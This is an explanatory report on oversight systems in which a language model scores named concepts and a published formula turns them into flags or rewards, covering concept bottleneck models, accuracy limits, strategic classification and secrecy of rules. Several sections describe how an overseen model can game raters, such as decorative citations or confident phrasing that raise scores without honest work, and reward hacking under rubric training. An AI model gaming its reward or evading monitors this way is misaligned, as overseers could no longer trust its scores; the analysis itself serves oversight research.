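# Language models that score named concepts for auditable oversight rules, and where this fails

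## How a concept-scored oversight system works

Concept-scored oversight uses one artificial intelligence system to check another. A language model reads a text or a record of actions and scores it on properties that people have named beforehand, such as "judgmental" or "cites a source". A short published formula then combines the scores into a verdict or a reward. Developers use these systems because deployed models now write and do far more than people could review by hand. The model scores separate properties because, if it gave only one overall judgment, nobody could tell what that judgment was based on.

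Papers use different names for the same parts, so this report uses the following terms. A concept is a property, described in ordinary language, that a person could check for in the text or action. The rater is the language model that scores concepts (papers also call it a grader, verifier or judge), and a concept score is the number it gives one concept in one case. The aggregation rule is the published formula that combines these scores. The overseen model is the one whose output goes to the rater. A holistic judge is a model that gives a single overall verdict. In model training, concepts mostly take the form of a rubric, a list of criteria with weights. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between model judges, which typically work from implicit criteria, and rubric grading, which uses explicit and structured ones.

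Scores for named concepts are useful because a moderator can check them against the conversation. If the system reports a high score for "asks for a password", she can open the conversation and look for the request. If it reports only "harmful, 0.93", she has no specific claim to check.

### The rule, and a worked example

The usual aggregation rule is a weighted sum:

total = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ

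Each s is a concept score, here between 0 and 1, and each w is that concept's weight. The system flags the case when the total exceeds a threshold.

Suppose an AI assistant has been working in someone's email and files, and a rater scores the transcript on three concepts. The threshold is 2.5.

| Concept | Weight | Score | Points | Points after the auditor's correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for data the task does not need | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
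| Hides an action from the user | 3 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Cites a source it did not open | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Total | | | 2.6 | 1.4 |

The total of 2.6 exceeds the threshold, so the system flags the transcript. An auditor finds, for example, that the assistant moved a file without comment but reported the move two messages later. She lowers the score for "hides an action" from 0.7 to 0.3. The system applies the rule again, the total falls to 1.4, and the system removes the flag. Researchers call this kind of correction an intervention.

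People can predict much of the system's behavior from its weights alone, before it handles any cases. Neither citing an unopened source nor asking for unneeded data can trigger a flag by itself, but the two together can. Hiding an action triggers a flag on its own if its score is above about 0.83. Anyone who finds that too lenient can propose another number.

The auditor can inspect the rule, the 0.7 score and the 2.1 points it contributed, but she cannot see how the rater reached the score. The unreported file move may have raised it, or an evasive tone, or something in the transcript unrelated to concealment. She can ask the rater for its reasons, but its answer may not describe the computation that produced the score. She can still judge the concept herself from the transcript, which is why it is important to use concepts that a person can check.

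### Where the idea comes from

The design descends from concept bottleneck models, which predict named concepts first and then predict the outcome from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes two versions for images. In the medical version, one network predicted ten properties that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space, from a knee x-ray. A second network predicted the severity of arthritis from those ten values alone. The other version predicted 112 attributes, such as wing color, from a photograph of a bird and used them to choose among 200 species. Face and animal recognition systems had used a similar approach in 2009, but neural networks that predict the answer directly from pixels overtook them. Koh and colleagues revived the idea by giving one layer of an ordinary neural network exactly one unit per concept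 and training each unit to match its concept.

The researchers were especially interested in intervention, in which a person corrects the model's concept values. For example, a radiologist who sees that the model mistook an image artifact for a bone spur can overwrite that value, and the second network recomputes the grade. The researchers simulated these corrections by substituting the true values from the dataset. Correcting two concepts cut the root-mean-square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. But one version, trained with too much emphasis on the final grade and too little on the concepts, became slightly less accurate when given the true values, because its units no longer matched the concepts they were named after. In a system like that, an auditor's accurate corrections could make the output less accurate.

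The concept predictor in these models needs training examples that someone has already labeled for every concept, which Koh and colleagues list as a drawback. A prompted language model doesn't need these examples. Someone writes a question, and the model answers it for each case. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Does the doctor note describe an elderly patient?", with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The method feeds the answers into a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability. Adding a concept then requires writing a question rather than labeling examples. That suits oversight, where people often learn what they should have asked about only after something has gone wrong.

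Labels collected to train a predictor also let developers measure how often it gets each concept right on cases it has not seen. A prompted rater doesn't come with such labels, so somebody has to label a sample to check its accuracy. Feng and colleagues warn that language models hallucinate and annotate some concepts incorrectly. However, developers do not usually train a prompted rater together with the aggregation rule, which removes the particular training pressure that pulled the failed x-ray model away from its concepts.

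Some systems learn to score concepts from another model's scores or labels. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) uses ChatGPT to propose the concepts and a second model to measure how close each training text is in meaning to each concept, then trains a concept layer to reproduce those measurements. *Interpretable Reward Modeling with Active Concept Bottlenecks* (Laguna, Kobalczyk and colleagues, 2025) trains a smaller predictor on GPT-4o's labels for ten concepts, from helpfulness to readability. High concept accuracy in these systems means agreement with another model, which is weaker evidence than agreement with people.

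### Hard and soft scores

A rater can return a hard score, which is yes or no, or a soft score, which is a probability or a graded number. To get soft scores, *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models* (2025) first prompted Llama3-70B, an open model from Meta, to rate responses against a rule with a number between 0 and 1, but the model usually returned 0, 0.5 or 1. The paper then rephrased each rule as a yes-or-no question and used the probability that the model gave to the word "Yes", much as Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) did at OpenAI in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*. This worked less well when the rule was unrelated to the text. For example, when the rule was about animal protection and the conversation was about cybercrime, neither answer made sense, and the probability fluctuated.

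Hard yes-or-no scores discard information that probabilities keep. In *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect using groups of answers for which they knew the true number of satisfied criteria. They had a small model, Mistral-7B, score every criterion, then ranked the answers in each group by their summed scores. The order was entirely correct for 74.6% of groups with probabilities and 31.4% with yes-or-no scores. Ties probably explain much of the gap, since two answers with the same number of yeses get the same total even when one actually satisfies more criteria.

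Soft scores are hard to interpret because nobody has defined what a value such as 0.2 means. In an example from Feng and colleagues, a person asked whether a blue-breasted bird has a gray breast writes 0, but a soft-scoring model may return 0.2 because the breast is blue or because the head is gray. A rule fitted to such scores can learn to treat 0.2 as a hint about the species, which a reader couldn't tell from the name "gray breast". Information that the rule can use but the concept's name doesn't cover is called leakage.

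The auditor in the transcript example faces the same vagueness when she enters a score herself. Once she has decided that the assistant did report the file move, she could enter 0.3 or 0. Either score lifts the flag here, but in a closer case the choice would decide the verdict, and the published rule doesn't specify which to use.

### How people set the weights

The simplest method is to write down a weight for each criterion. HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations with physician-written rubrics, uses criteria worth between −10 and +10 points. The scorer adds up the points for every criterion an answer meets, divides by the total positive points available, and clips the result to between 0 and 1 (*OpenAIs HealthBench in Action*, 2025). In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) started from verbal labels and assigned 1.0 to essential criteria, 0.7 to important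 ones, 0.3 to optional ones and 0.9 to avoiding a pitfall.

Small choices in the formula can matter more than the weights. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a version that gives an answer points for each bad property it avoids, then divides the total by the sum of the weights' absolute values. For a rubric with two good properties worth 5 points each and one bad property worth −10, an answer with none of the three scores 0 under the HealthBench rule and 0.5 under this one. A model in training could therefore earn half the maximum reward for a useless answer. Anyone can find this problem by working through the formula by hand, which is one advantage of having a formula.

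The other method is to fit the weights to labeled cases. *SafetyAnalyst* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that decides whether a request to a chatbot is safe to fulfill. A language model lists who might be affected, which harms and benefits might reach them, and how likely, severe and immediate each effect would be. A separate formula with 28 weights adds the harms and subtracts the benefits. Li and colleagues fitted the weights to 500 prompts, half harmful and half benign. Oddly, defamation received the largest weight of any category of harmful action, ahead of child harm, and a benefit counted for only about 7.6% as much as a harm. A policy team might well object to these weights, which they could not have seen in a holistic judge, and the system lets them put in their own numbers.

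Fitting can also leave a system with no fixed rule. In the reward model of Laguna and colleagues, a network produces new weights for every prompt. A reader can look up the weights used in any one case, but there is no single list to publish and debate in advance.

How much a concept counts in practice depends on the rater's scores as well as the concept's fixed weight. Fan and colleagues define a criterion's gain as the rater's average score when the criterion truly holds minus its average score when it does not. They show that a criterion's influence on the expected total is its weight multiplied by its gain. In the transcript example, using made-up averages, the rater might give "hides an action" 0.7 when the assistant did hide something and 0.3 when it did not, a gain of 0.4. For "asks for data the task does not need", the averages might be 0.95 and 0.05, a gain of 0.9. The effective weights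 are then 3 × 0.4 = 1.2 and 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. The published rule treats hiding an action as more serious, but asking for unneeded data has more influence on the expected total.

This worry is plausible, since with Mistral-7B and probability scores the gains averaged 0.71 with a standard deviation of roughly 0.35. The problem is also hard to fix. When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to equalize the gains, the share of groups in the right order fell from 74.6% to 71.7%. The published weights record what the designers care about, but checking whether the system behaves accordingly requires data on the rater.

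### Flagging, rewarding and advising

The transcript example and SafetyAnalyst both use concept scores to flag cases. When a case's total score meets a threshold, a person reviews the case or the system blocks it. A low score does not reward the overseen model unless its developers later train it on the flags.

In training, the total becomes the reward. The overseen model writes several answers to the same prompt, the rater scores each one against the rubric, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to produce high-scoring kinds of answer more often. Gunjal and colleagues did this with 16 answers per prompt and rubrics of 7 to 20 items, which a stronger language model had written from reference answers. They compared two ways of computing the reward. In the first, the rater judged each criterion separately and a weighted sum combined the verdicts. In the second, the rater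 used the whole rubric to give the answer a single rating from 1 to 10.

The single rating gave the strongest results overall, and on HealthBench it beat training on a judge without a rubric by up to 31% in relative terms. This is awkward for oversight because the rater weighs the criteria internally, so people can read the criteria but not the rule that combines them. Gunjal and colleagues acknowledge that the weighted sum is easier to interpret and leave the choice to practitioners.

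A person making a decision can also use concept scores as advice. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 705 participants. Some classified emails as fraudulent or legitimate, and others sorted photographs of sparrows into two species. Each participant classified ten items, and the model was right on eight of them for those who had its help. One group worked alone, one saw the model's answer, one also saw which of six concepts the model had detected, and one could switch the concepts on and off and see the answer change.

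With the sparrows, people working alone were right 73% of the time, those who saw only the model's answer 79%, and those who could change the concepts 83%. The difference between 79% and 83% became statistically significant only after the researchers excluded participants who never changed a concept, and those who remained may have been more motivated. Participants were right on 88% of the trials where they changed at least one concept and 79% of the rest. With the emails, any kind of model support raised accuracy from 76% to between 81% and 83%, and changing concepts didn't improve it further.

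Bogani and colleagues suggest that the concepts account for part of the difference. People can check whether a sparrow has a striped chest, but whether an email shows "time pressure" or an "operational tone" is a matter of opinion. Most oversight concepts, such as "judgmental", are more like the email cues, so the sparrow result is probably the wrong one to rely on. In both studies, about a third of the participants who could change concepts never did. Even with the sparrows, participants changed only 33% of the wrong values, and a right to correct scores gives little protection if reviewers leave most errors in place.

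### Three ways to fail

Researchers have tested three ways a readable rule can fail. The first is lost accuracy. If the list of concepts is incomplete, meaning it omits something in the case that bears on the outcome, the rule will miss what an unrestricted model could have caught. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that struggles to recognize reptiles because it lacks the concept "scales". The second is leakage, in which the scores carry information that nobody put on the list. Espinosa Zarlenga argues that when the list is incomplete, some of this information may be what keeps the system accurate. The third is gaming, in which an overseen model rewarded for its concept scores learns to raise them without improving the quality they stand for. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training on a weighted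 sum of rubric verdicts cut the appropriateness of a model's answers from 54.1 to 26.0, judged by criteria that physicians wrote and the researchers kept out of the training.

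## What theory shows about accuracy limits and incentives

Two bodies of theory are relevant to these failures. Information theory limits how accurate any rule can be when it uses only a given list of concepts. Incentive theory, from economics and computer science, describes how people or programs behave when a rule scores them and they are rewarded for high scores. This section starts with the accuracy limit because it holds even when nobody is trying to influence the scores.

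### The accuracy limit

Let X stand for a whole case, such as a transcript, C for its concept scores and Y for the true outcome, such as whether the conversation was harmful. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y, in bits, that remains for someone who has read the whole case. H(Y|C) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who has seen only the scores. The mutual information I(Y;X|C) is how much a person who has the scores would still learn about Y by reading the case:

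I(Y;X|C) = H(Y|C) − H(Y|X,C)

The rater computes C from X, so anyone who has X gains nothing from also having C, and H(Y|X,C) equals H(Y|X). Substituting and rearranging gives

H(Y|C) = H(Y|X) + I(Y;X|C)

Even the most careful reader of the case would be left with some uncertainty, H(Y|X), perhaps because the transcript does not show what the user did next. The rest of the uncertainty, I(Y;X|C), is due to information in the case that the concepts leave out. No aggregation rule, whether a weighted sum or a large neural network, can recover this information, because the rule receives only C. A concept list is complete when I(Y;X|C) is zero. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) writes this condition as p(y|c) = p(y|c,x) and notes that real problems typically violate it.

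Suppose 100 conversations get identical concept scores: yes for "asks for a password" and no for everything else. Seventy are scams and 30 are ordinary password resets. A rule has to treat identical inputs alike, so it can flag all 100 and be wrong about 30, or clear all 100 and be wrong about 70. Flagging a random 70% would average 42 errors. The scores leave about 0.88 bits of uncertainty per conversation about whether it is a scam. If a careful reader could always tell a scam from a reset, all of that uncertainty is due to the concept list.

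A better rater would not help here, because this one correctly found a password request in all 100 conversations. An auditor would have no scores to correct. Adding another concept, such as "the user asked to reset an account", would help. Suppose that concept is absent in 65 of the 70 scams and 3 of the 30 resets. The best rule would then flag the conversations where it is absent, missing 5 scams and wrongly flagging 3 resets, for 8 errors instead of 30.

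A rater that adds random mistakes to the true concept values can only do worse than the limit. If a system with these concepts gets its error below 30%, its scores must contain information beyond the concept values, which is called leakage. For instance, the rater might return 0.9 for "asks for a password" when the conversation looks like a scam and 0.7 when it does not. *Quantifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (2025) describes models that get around the limit by openly giving the final predictor extra information alongside the concepts, such as an embedding (a list of numbers with no assigned meanings). An auditor could not check that part of the input.

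A good overall figure can coexist with many errors on the cases that matter. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) gives a formula for the best accuracy that a single yes-or-no concept allows when there are two outcomes, coded +1 and −1:

best accuracy = ½ + ½ × Σ |average outcome at that concept value| × share of cases with that value

Suppose 20% of conversations contain a password request, and 70% of those are harmful. If a harmful conversation counts as +1 and a harmless one as −1, the average outcome among them is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Suppose also that 95% of the other conversations are harmless, for an average of 0.9 in absolute value. The best rule based on password requests then has an accuracy of ½ + ½ × (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8) = 90%, but 30% of the conversations it flags are harmless.

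*On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) estimates completeness by training a small network to reproduce a model's predictions from the concept scores alone and measuring how often it succeeds. According to the paper, a set of concepts can score well on this measure and still make no sense to people, in which case the model may be relying on something hard to explain. A high completeness score is therefore reassuring for oversight only if the concepts also match their names.

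The identity doesn't give the size of the loss for any real list, so measuring it requires experiments that compare concept-based rules with unrestricted models. Not every error is evidence against the list, since part of a 30% error rate may come from people disagreeing about which conversations are harmful. If a written policy defines a violation as any case with certain listed properties, those properties are complete by definition for that policy.

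### Subjects who adapt to the rule

The 70 and 30 above describe conversations before anyone reacted to the rule. If scammers learn that password requests trigger a flag, they will ask for something else, and the proportions will change. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects inputs. Contestant sees the rule and may change the input, at a cost. Contestant gets +1 for acceptance or −1 for rejection, minus the cost of the change, so turning a rejected input into an accepted one is worthwhile only if the change costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the share of cases the rule gets right, judged by the original input.

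Their example is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a student does, but parents who know that the school counts books can buy more. Suppose that students from homes with more than 120 books are the ones who will do well. The school is Jury and each family is Contestant. Each extra book costs a family 0.02 and admission is worth 2, so a family will buy up to 99 books to get in. If the school raises its cutoff from 120 to 220, a family with 121 books buys 99 and is accepted, while a family with 120 would need 100, at a cost of exactly 2, and doesn't buy them. The school classifies every family correctly, but qualified families with fewer than 220 books have to buy more just to be admitted.

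Raising the threshold like this requires knowing what manipulation costs. When the costs have a fairly simple structure, as in the book example, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy. They also prove that, for general costs, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable (NP-hard). In their test on review spam from a Brazilian social network, the method beat a standard classifier even when they had modeled the costs somewhat wrongly and there was only a little gaming.

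The game describes a person trying to get a harmful conversation past a monitor reasonably well. It fits model training less well because every change in the game counts as manipulation, whereas developers who reward an overseen model for citing sources want it to change by checking its claims.

### When a rule can reward honest work

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2019), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, allow for both kinds of change. An agent divides a fixed budget of effort among several actions, each of which raises one or more scores at some rate, possibly with diminishing returns. The evaluator sees only the scores and publishes a rule that combines them into a total. The agent then divides its effort to make that total as large as possible. Kleinberg and Raghavan ask whether any rule will lead the agent to spend its effort on the action the evaluator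 wants.

Suppose a model answers factual questions, and a rater scores each answer on "cites sources" and "answer is correct". Because the scores come from a rater, the second can rise without the answer being any more correct. One unit of effort on real checking raises each score by 1. One unit on adding citations for show raises the first score by 3 and doesn't change the second. This example leaves out confident phrasing for now.

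| One unit of effort spent on | Cites sources | Answer is correct | Total with weights 1 and 1 | Total with weights 1 and 2 | Total with weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Decorating with citations | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Confident phrasing | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 6 |

With equal weights, decoration earns 3 and checking earns 2. They tie when "answer is correct" has twice the weight of "cites sources", and checking earns more when the ratio is higher. The designer can therefore fix this problem by changing one published weight.

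Suppose the model can also phrase its answers confidently, which raises the second score, "answer is correct", by 2. The weights that discourage decoration make phrasing more attractive. Checking does at least as well as phrasing only if the first weight is at least as large as the second, and at least as well as decoration only if the second is at least twice the first. Only zero weights satisfy both conditions. This is because the model can split one unit of effort equally between decoration and phrasing and get scores of 1.5 and 1, compared with 1 and 1 for checking.

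Kleinberg and Raghavan turn this kind of comparison into an exact condition. They define the substitutability, κ, of the action the evaluator wants as the least total effort, on any mix of actions, that raises every score by at least as much as one unit of that action does. κ is never above 1, since the mix can simply be one unit of the action itself. If κ equals 1, some weighted sum of the scores makes it optimal to spend the whole budget on the action, though other choices may be equally good. If κ is below 1, an agent that maximizes its total score will spend nothing on the action. In the example, a third of a unit of decoration and half a unit of phrasing reproduce the scores from one unit of checking, so κ is 5/6 and the model can get those scores without checking, using a sixth less effort.

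When κ is below 1, the result holds for every rule in which raising a score never lowers the total and raising at least one score always increases it, so a more elaborate formula of this kind doesn't help. For example, rewarding the model according to its lower score would require it to do well on both, but 0.4 units of decoration and 0.6 of phrasing give 1.2 on each score, so the model still does better by faking. The same theorem supports using readable rules, because whenever any such rule can induce the desired effort, a plain weighted sum can too.

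A teacher can get students to do honest work even when cheating raises each individual score more for the same effort. In Kleinberg and Raghavan's classroom example, one unit of effort spent studying raises both a test score and a homework score by 2, while one unit spent cheating on either raises only that score by 3. Matching the gains from one unit of studying would take two thirds of a unit of cheating on the test and another two thirds on the homework, which is more than one unit in total. A teacher who balances the weights on the two scores properly can therefore get the student to study.

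This suggests an argument for longer concept lists. Suppose that honest work raises every score by 1, and that each score has its own trick that raises it by 3 without affecting the others. With three or more equally weighted concepts, honest work raises the total score at least as much as any single trick. The argument fails if one trick works on many concepts. If a confident tone raised every score by 1.1, κ would be below 1 however long the list was. The number of concepts therefore matters less than whether a rater's mistakes are separate or shared.

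Without adding new concepts, the designer can try to make the rater harder to fool, though it wouldn't have to be immune to confident phrasing. If decoration is still worth 3, checking becomes a possible best choice once phrasing raises its score by no more than 1.5, because 1/3 + 1/1.5 = 1.

Repeated testing is another possible way to encourage improvement over gaming. Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), in *Multi-Level Strategic Classification*, model an agent that faces a series of tests. It moves up to a harder, better-rewarded test when it passes and down when it fails. Gaming takes less effort than improving, but improvement partly carries over to the next test. If the agent values next period's reward at a fraction β of this period's and keeps a fraction γ of its skill, the effective effort of improving falls to (1 − βγ) times the immediate effort. With both fractions at 0.9, improving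 can take up to about five times as much effort as gaming and still be worth encouraging. A trained model does retain what it learns, but the rubric training described earlier rewards each answer separately, so the reward gives the model no incentive to improve for later answers.

### Qualities that nobody scores

Omitting a concept does more harm once the overseen model is adapting. A monitor that lacks the concept misclassifies some cases, but if the same scores are used as a reward, the model also learns that effort on that concept is not rewarded.

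Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply a standard result from labor economics, that workers neglect the tasks their employer does not measure. In their model, a parameter λ between 0 and 1 describes how much scores drive the AI's behavior, as opposed to goals it has already taken on from its designers. The AI weights a scored quality by λ times its reward plus (1 − λ) times its true importance, and an unscored quality by only the second term. They prove that the AI gives unscored qualities less effort than the designers would want, or at most the same amount.

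Scoring only one of two equally important qualities can greatly distort how effort is split between them. If each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, the ideal split is half and half. With λ at 0.8, the effective weights are 1 for the scored quality and 0.2 for the unscored one. The best effort levels are proportional to the squares of those weights, so the unscored quality gets about 4% of the effort.

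Wang and Huang argue that AI agents with many tools make this worse, because each pair of tools can go wrong in its own way. If every pair matters, 10 tools bring 55 qualities to check and 20 tools bring 210, while evaluation budgets usually grow more slowly. The conclusion depends heavily on that assumption about pairs, and a broad concept such as "took an action the user did not authorize" might cover many of them at once. Their claim that a single overall score is the worst case, because it gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, seems mistaken. A weighted sum of concepts also reaches the model as a single number in training, and a holistic judge whose score reflected every quality in the right proportions would give perfect incentives. The incentives depend on whether each quality affects the reward, and named concepts let people check which ones are supposed to.

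In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study an AI that keeps improving a proxy containing only some of the attributes people care about, in a world where the attributes compete for resources. If the process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the AI could lower it further to raise one the proxy counts. In one example, a recommendation system has four equally valued attributes (advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being), whose squares can add up to at most 100. The best total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the proxy counts only revenue and engagement and no attribute can fall below zero, those two rise to about 7.1 each, the others fall to zero, and the total is about 14. If the neglected attributes can become very negative and no gain elsewhere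 can make up for that, the loss has no limit.

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulated example, people benefit at first, and their total benefit falls only as optimization continues. They also show that people can end up better off if they keep changing the proxy as they see its effects. This favors rules that people can read and edit, provided somebody notices the neglected quality in time. The model's pessimistic result depends on qualities competing with each other. When the same work improves both a scored and an unscored quality, the distortion shrinks, as Wang and Huang acknowledge.

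Concepts such as "cites sources" raise a related problem, since a citation is valuable mainly as a means to a correct answer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example in which an agent receives a large reward for reaching a goal and a small one for an intermediate step. An agent that reaches the goal must then spend a long time in an ordinary state, so it earns a higher average reward by staying at the intermediate step indefinitely. Even a small reward for the means is therefore enough to keep the agent from the goal. The example depends on the agent collecting reward over a long period, so it is more relevant to long agent tasks than to single answers.

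### Publishing or hiding the rule

Hardt and colleagues consider secrecy a fragile way to prevent people from gaming a rule, since information leaks and outsiders can infer the rule from its decisions, although they allow that secrecy may sometimes be necessary. Kleinberg and Raghavan add that secrecy favors insiders who know how the system works.

Secrecy can also make the rule less accurate. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) defines the price of opacity as the error rate when people have to guess the rule minus the error rate when they know it. In the admissions example, the school set its cutoff at 220, assuming that qualified families would buy enough books to reach it. A family with 130 books that guesses the cutoff is 200 will buy 70 and fall short. If it guesses 240, it finds the 110 books it would need too expensive and buys none. Either way,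 the school rejects a qualified student whose family would have bought enough books if it had known the cutoff.

Ghalme and colleagues prove a sufficient condition for secrecy to make the decision-maker less accurate. Let E be the group of people whose final result differs depending on whether they know the rule or guess it. Within E, secrecy corrects the decision for people the open rule gets wrong and makes it wrong for everyone else. So if E's share of the population is more than twice the open rule's error rate, secrecy causes more errors than it corrects. E can be large even when people's guesses are nearly right, because many of them aim for a point just past the cutoff.

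Ghalme and colleagues used data from 20,222 loan applications and simulated applicants who each learned the rule from a sample of past decisions. The price of opacity was about 9 percentage points for small samples and still about 4 points when each applicant had seen 4,096 decisions. They also found cases where the price was negative, meaning that secrecy helped. Secrecy does harm when the decision-maker can't predict what people will guess, and so can't take their responses into account when choosing the rule.

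Keeping the rule secret can also lead to more mistakes when the rule keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) models people who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Even after the decision-maker finds the right rule, people keep adapting to the old ones, so mistakes continue until the old rules carry little weight. If each rule counts 90% as much as the one that replaced it, the worst-case number of mistakes can be about ten times higher than when the rule is public.

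The case for secrecy is strongest when people cannot learn the rule and have too little to gain from acting on a guess. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (Cohen, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example with two types of applicant. Two thirds are qualified, and the rest can imitate them, though doing so uses up three quarters of the value of being accepted. If the firm publishes its exact rule, the unqualified imitate and the firm is right only two thirds of the time. If it says only that it accepts one of the two types, and applicants consider both equally likely, imitation no longer improves anyone's chances. Nobody imitates, and the firm is right every time. A more realistic example is an employer who tells candidates which topics an interview will cover but not the questions.

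Hiding the weights in a pay scheme can reduce gaming. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) models a worker with two tasks who knows better than the employer which one is easier. Under an open linear pay scheme, the worker concentrates on the easier task. If the employer will instead choose at random between two sets of task weights after the work is done, a worker who dislikes risk spreads effort across both tasks as insurance. But the open scheme is better for the employer if the worker is not risk-averse enough, if the worker has no private knowledge about the tasks, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort.

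Standard reinforcement learning pushes a model toward higher average reward, regardless of risk. If a coin toss sets the two concepts' weights to either 1 and 3 or 3 and 1, the average weights are 2 and 2. Decoration then gets an average reward of 6 and checking gets 4, the same as if the designer had published equal weights. In the version with confident phrasing, random weights would fail even with a risk-averse model, because faking scores higher on both concepts and so gets more reward whichever weights come up.

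Publishing a rule can also improve outcomes if what people do to satisfy it helps. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) gives the example of a car insurer that offers a discount for completing a driving course. If the course teaches people to drive safely, the insurer wants customers to know about the discount and take the course. In the paper's linear model, a rule that weights every feature by its true causal effect stays accurate however people respond, and the changes it encourages never make the average outcome worse.

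When something that affects the outcome is hidden from the decision-maker, the rule that predicts best, the rule that improves behavior most and the rule that gives the true causal weights can all be different. For example, careful drivers may tend to own minivans, so minivan ownership predicts fewer accidents, but someone who buys a minivan to get an insurance discount drives no better than before. Similarly, "cites sources" may well predict good answers without improving them. Rewarding "the cited page supports the claim" is more likely to improve them, because that is difficult to satisfy without doing at least some of the checking.

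### What carries over to a model in training

Unlike a person, a model in training can learn to game a rule without reading it or even representing it as a rule. If answers with extra citations earn more reward, training makes such answers more common. Leaving the rubric out of the model's prompt therefore hides very little, and publishing it for auditors reveals little that the reward would not. Secrecy is more useful for concepts that never enter the reward, which developers can use as an independent check. The check stops being independent if developers repeatedly use its results to choose between training runs.

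The effort model carries over best. It requires only that different behaviors raise different scores at different rates and that the total score drives behavior. Its impossibility result applies to a language model that has found the best available strategy, but training may stop well before that. Training also can't reinforce a trick that the model never tries. On the other hand, Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the designer knows the rates. A designer can estimate them by adding citations or confident phrasing to existing answers and scoring them again, but during training the model may write answers unlike any in that test. Wang and Huang conjecture that sufficiently capable systems will start producing work that is harder to evaluate, in which case training itself would change the rates.

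The effort model also assumes that a higher total is always possible, whereas a rubric score usually stops at 1. If honest work already earns full marks, gaming the rubric can at best earn the same score, and the model's behavior then depends on which approach it started with or found first.

The assumptions about secrecy apply less well to model training. The lender could not see the simulated loan applicants' guesses, but developers can read a model's answers throughout training and revise the rule. This removes much of the harm from secrecy that Ghalme and colleagues identify. The lag in Shao and colleagues' model has a plausible counterpart, since a language model trained on last month's rubric will keep following it for a while after the rubric changes. But Shao and colleagues caution that existing results for learning agents do not transfer directly to their setting, and Shavit and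 colleagues assume new people in every round, whereas training updates the same model throughout.

The original game may apply with few changes to a monitor that only flags cases. The people whose conversations it scores can read a published rule, and they have to give something up to get around it. For example, a scammer who can no longer ask for a password has to settle for a less useful detail. A deployed model can also respond to a published rule if the rule appears in its training data or in documents it reads while working. It would need some reason to avoid being flagged, but not a reward for doing so.

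## Benchmark comparisons: how much accuracy does a concept list cost?

Researchers estimate how much accuracy is lost by using a real concept list by training two models on the same labeled texts. One predicts the label from concept scores alone, while the other, usually a fine-tuned language model, can use everything in the text. The measured loss is the difference between their accuracies on new texts. It includes the effects of information missing from the list, the rater's mistakes, and any weakness in the rule.

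In the text studies below, concept models lose between zero and almost 12 percentage points of accuracy. The best ones lost nothing when sorting encyclopedia entries by category, and the largest loss was in distinguishing seven kinds of reply to hate speech. Some of the studies that found no loss used an easy task or a weak comparison model, so they are not good evidence that a concept list would preserve accuracy in oversight.

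### Sorting texts by topic

Ludan and colleagues introduced text bottleneck models in 2023. GPT-4 proposes concepts by examining texts that the current rule gets wrong, then scores every text on those concepts, and a linear rule predicts the label from those scores. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* calculates that scoring the 560,000 texts in DBpedia, a set of encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, on 476 concepts would take about 267 million queries.

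That paper therefore tests a cheaper stand-in that uses the open model Llama3-8B to label only 1,000 texts per dataset. Its accuracy was 89.7% on AG News, which has four news topics, compared with 95.1% for RoBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned on the task. On DBpedia, the figures were 98.4% and 99.2%. On two sets of reviews, the stand-in's accuracy was about 2 points below RoBERTa's. The small number of labeled texts may explain part of the gap.

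The paper's own system trains a concept layer on text-similarity scores. It uses 208 to 476 concepts per dataset, which ChatGPT proposed separately for each category, and predicts the label from a sparse weighted sum of the layer's outputs. Its accuracy on AG News was 90.1% at first and 94.5% after a step called concept correction, which almost closed the gap with RoBERTa.

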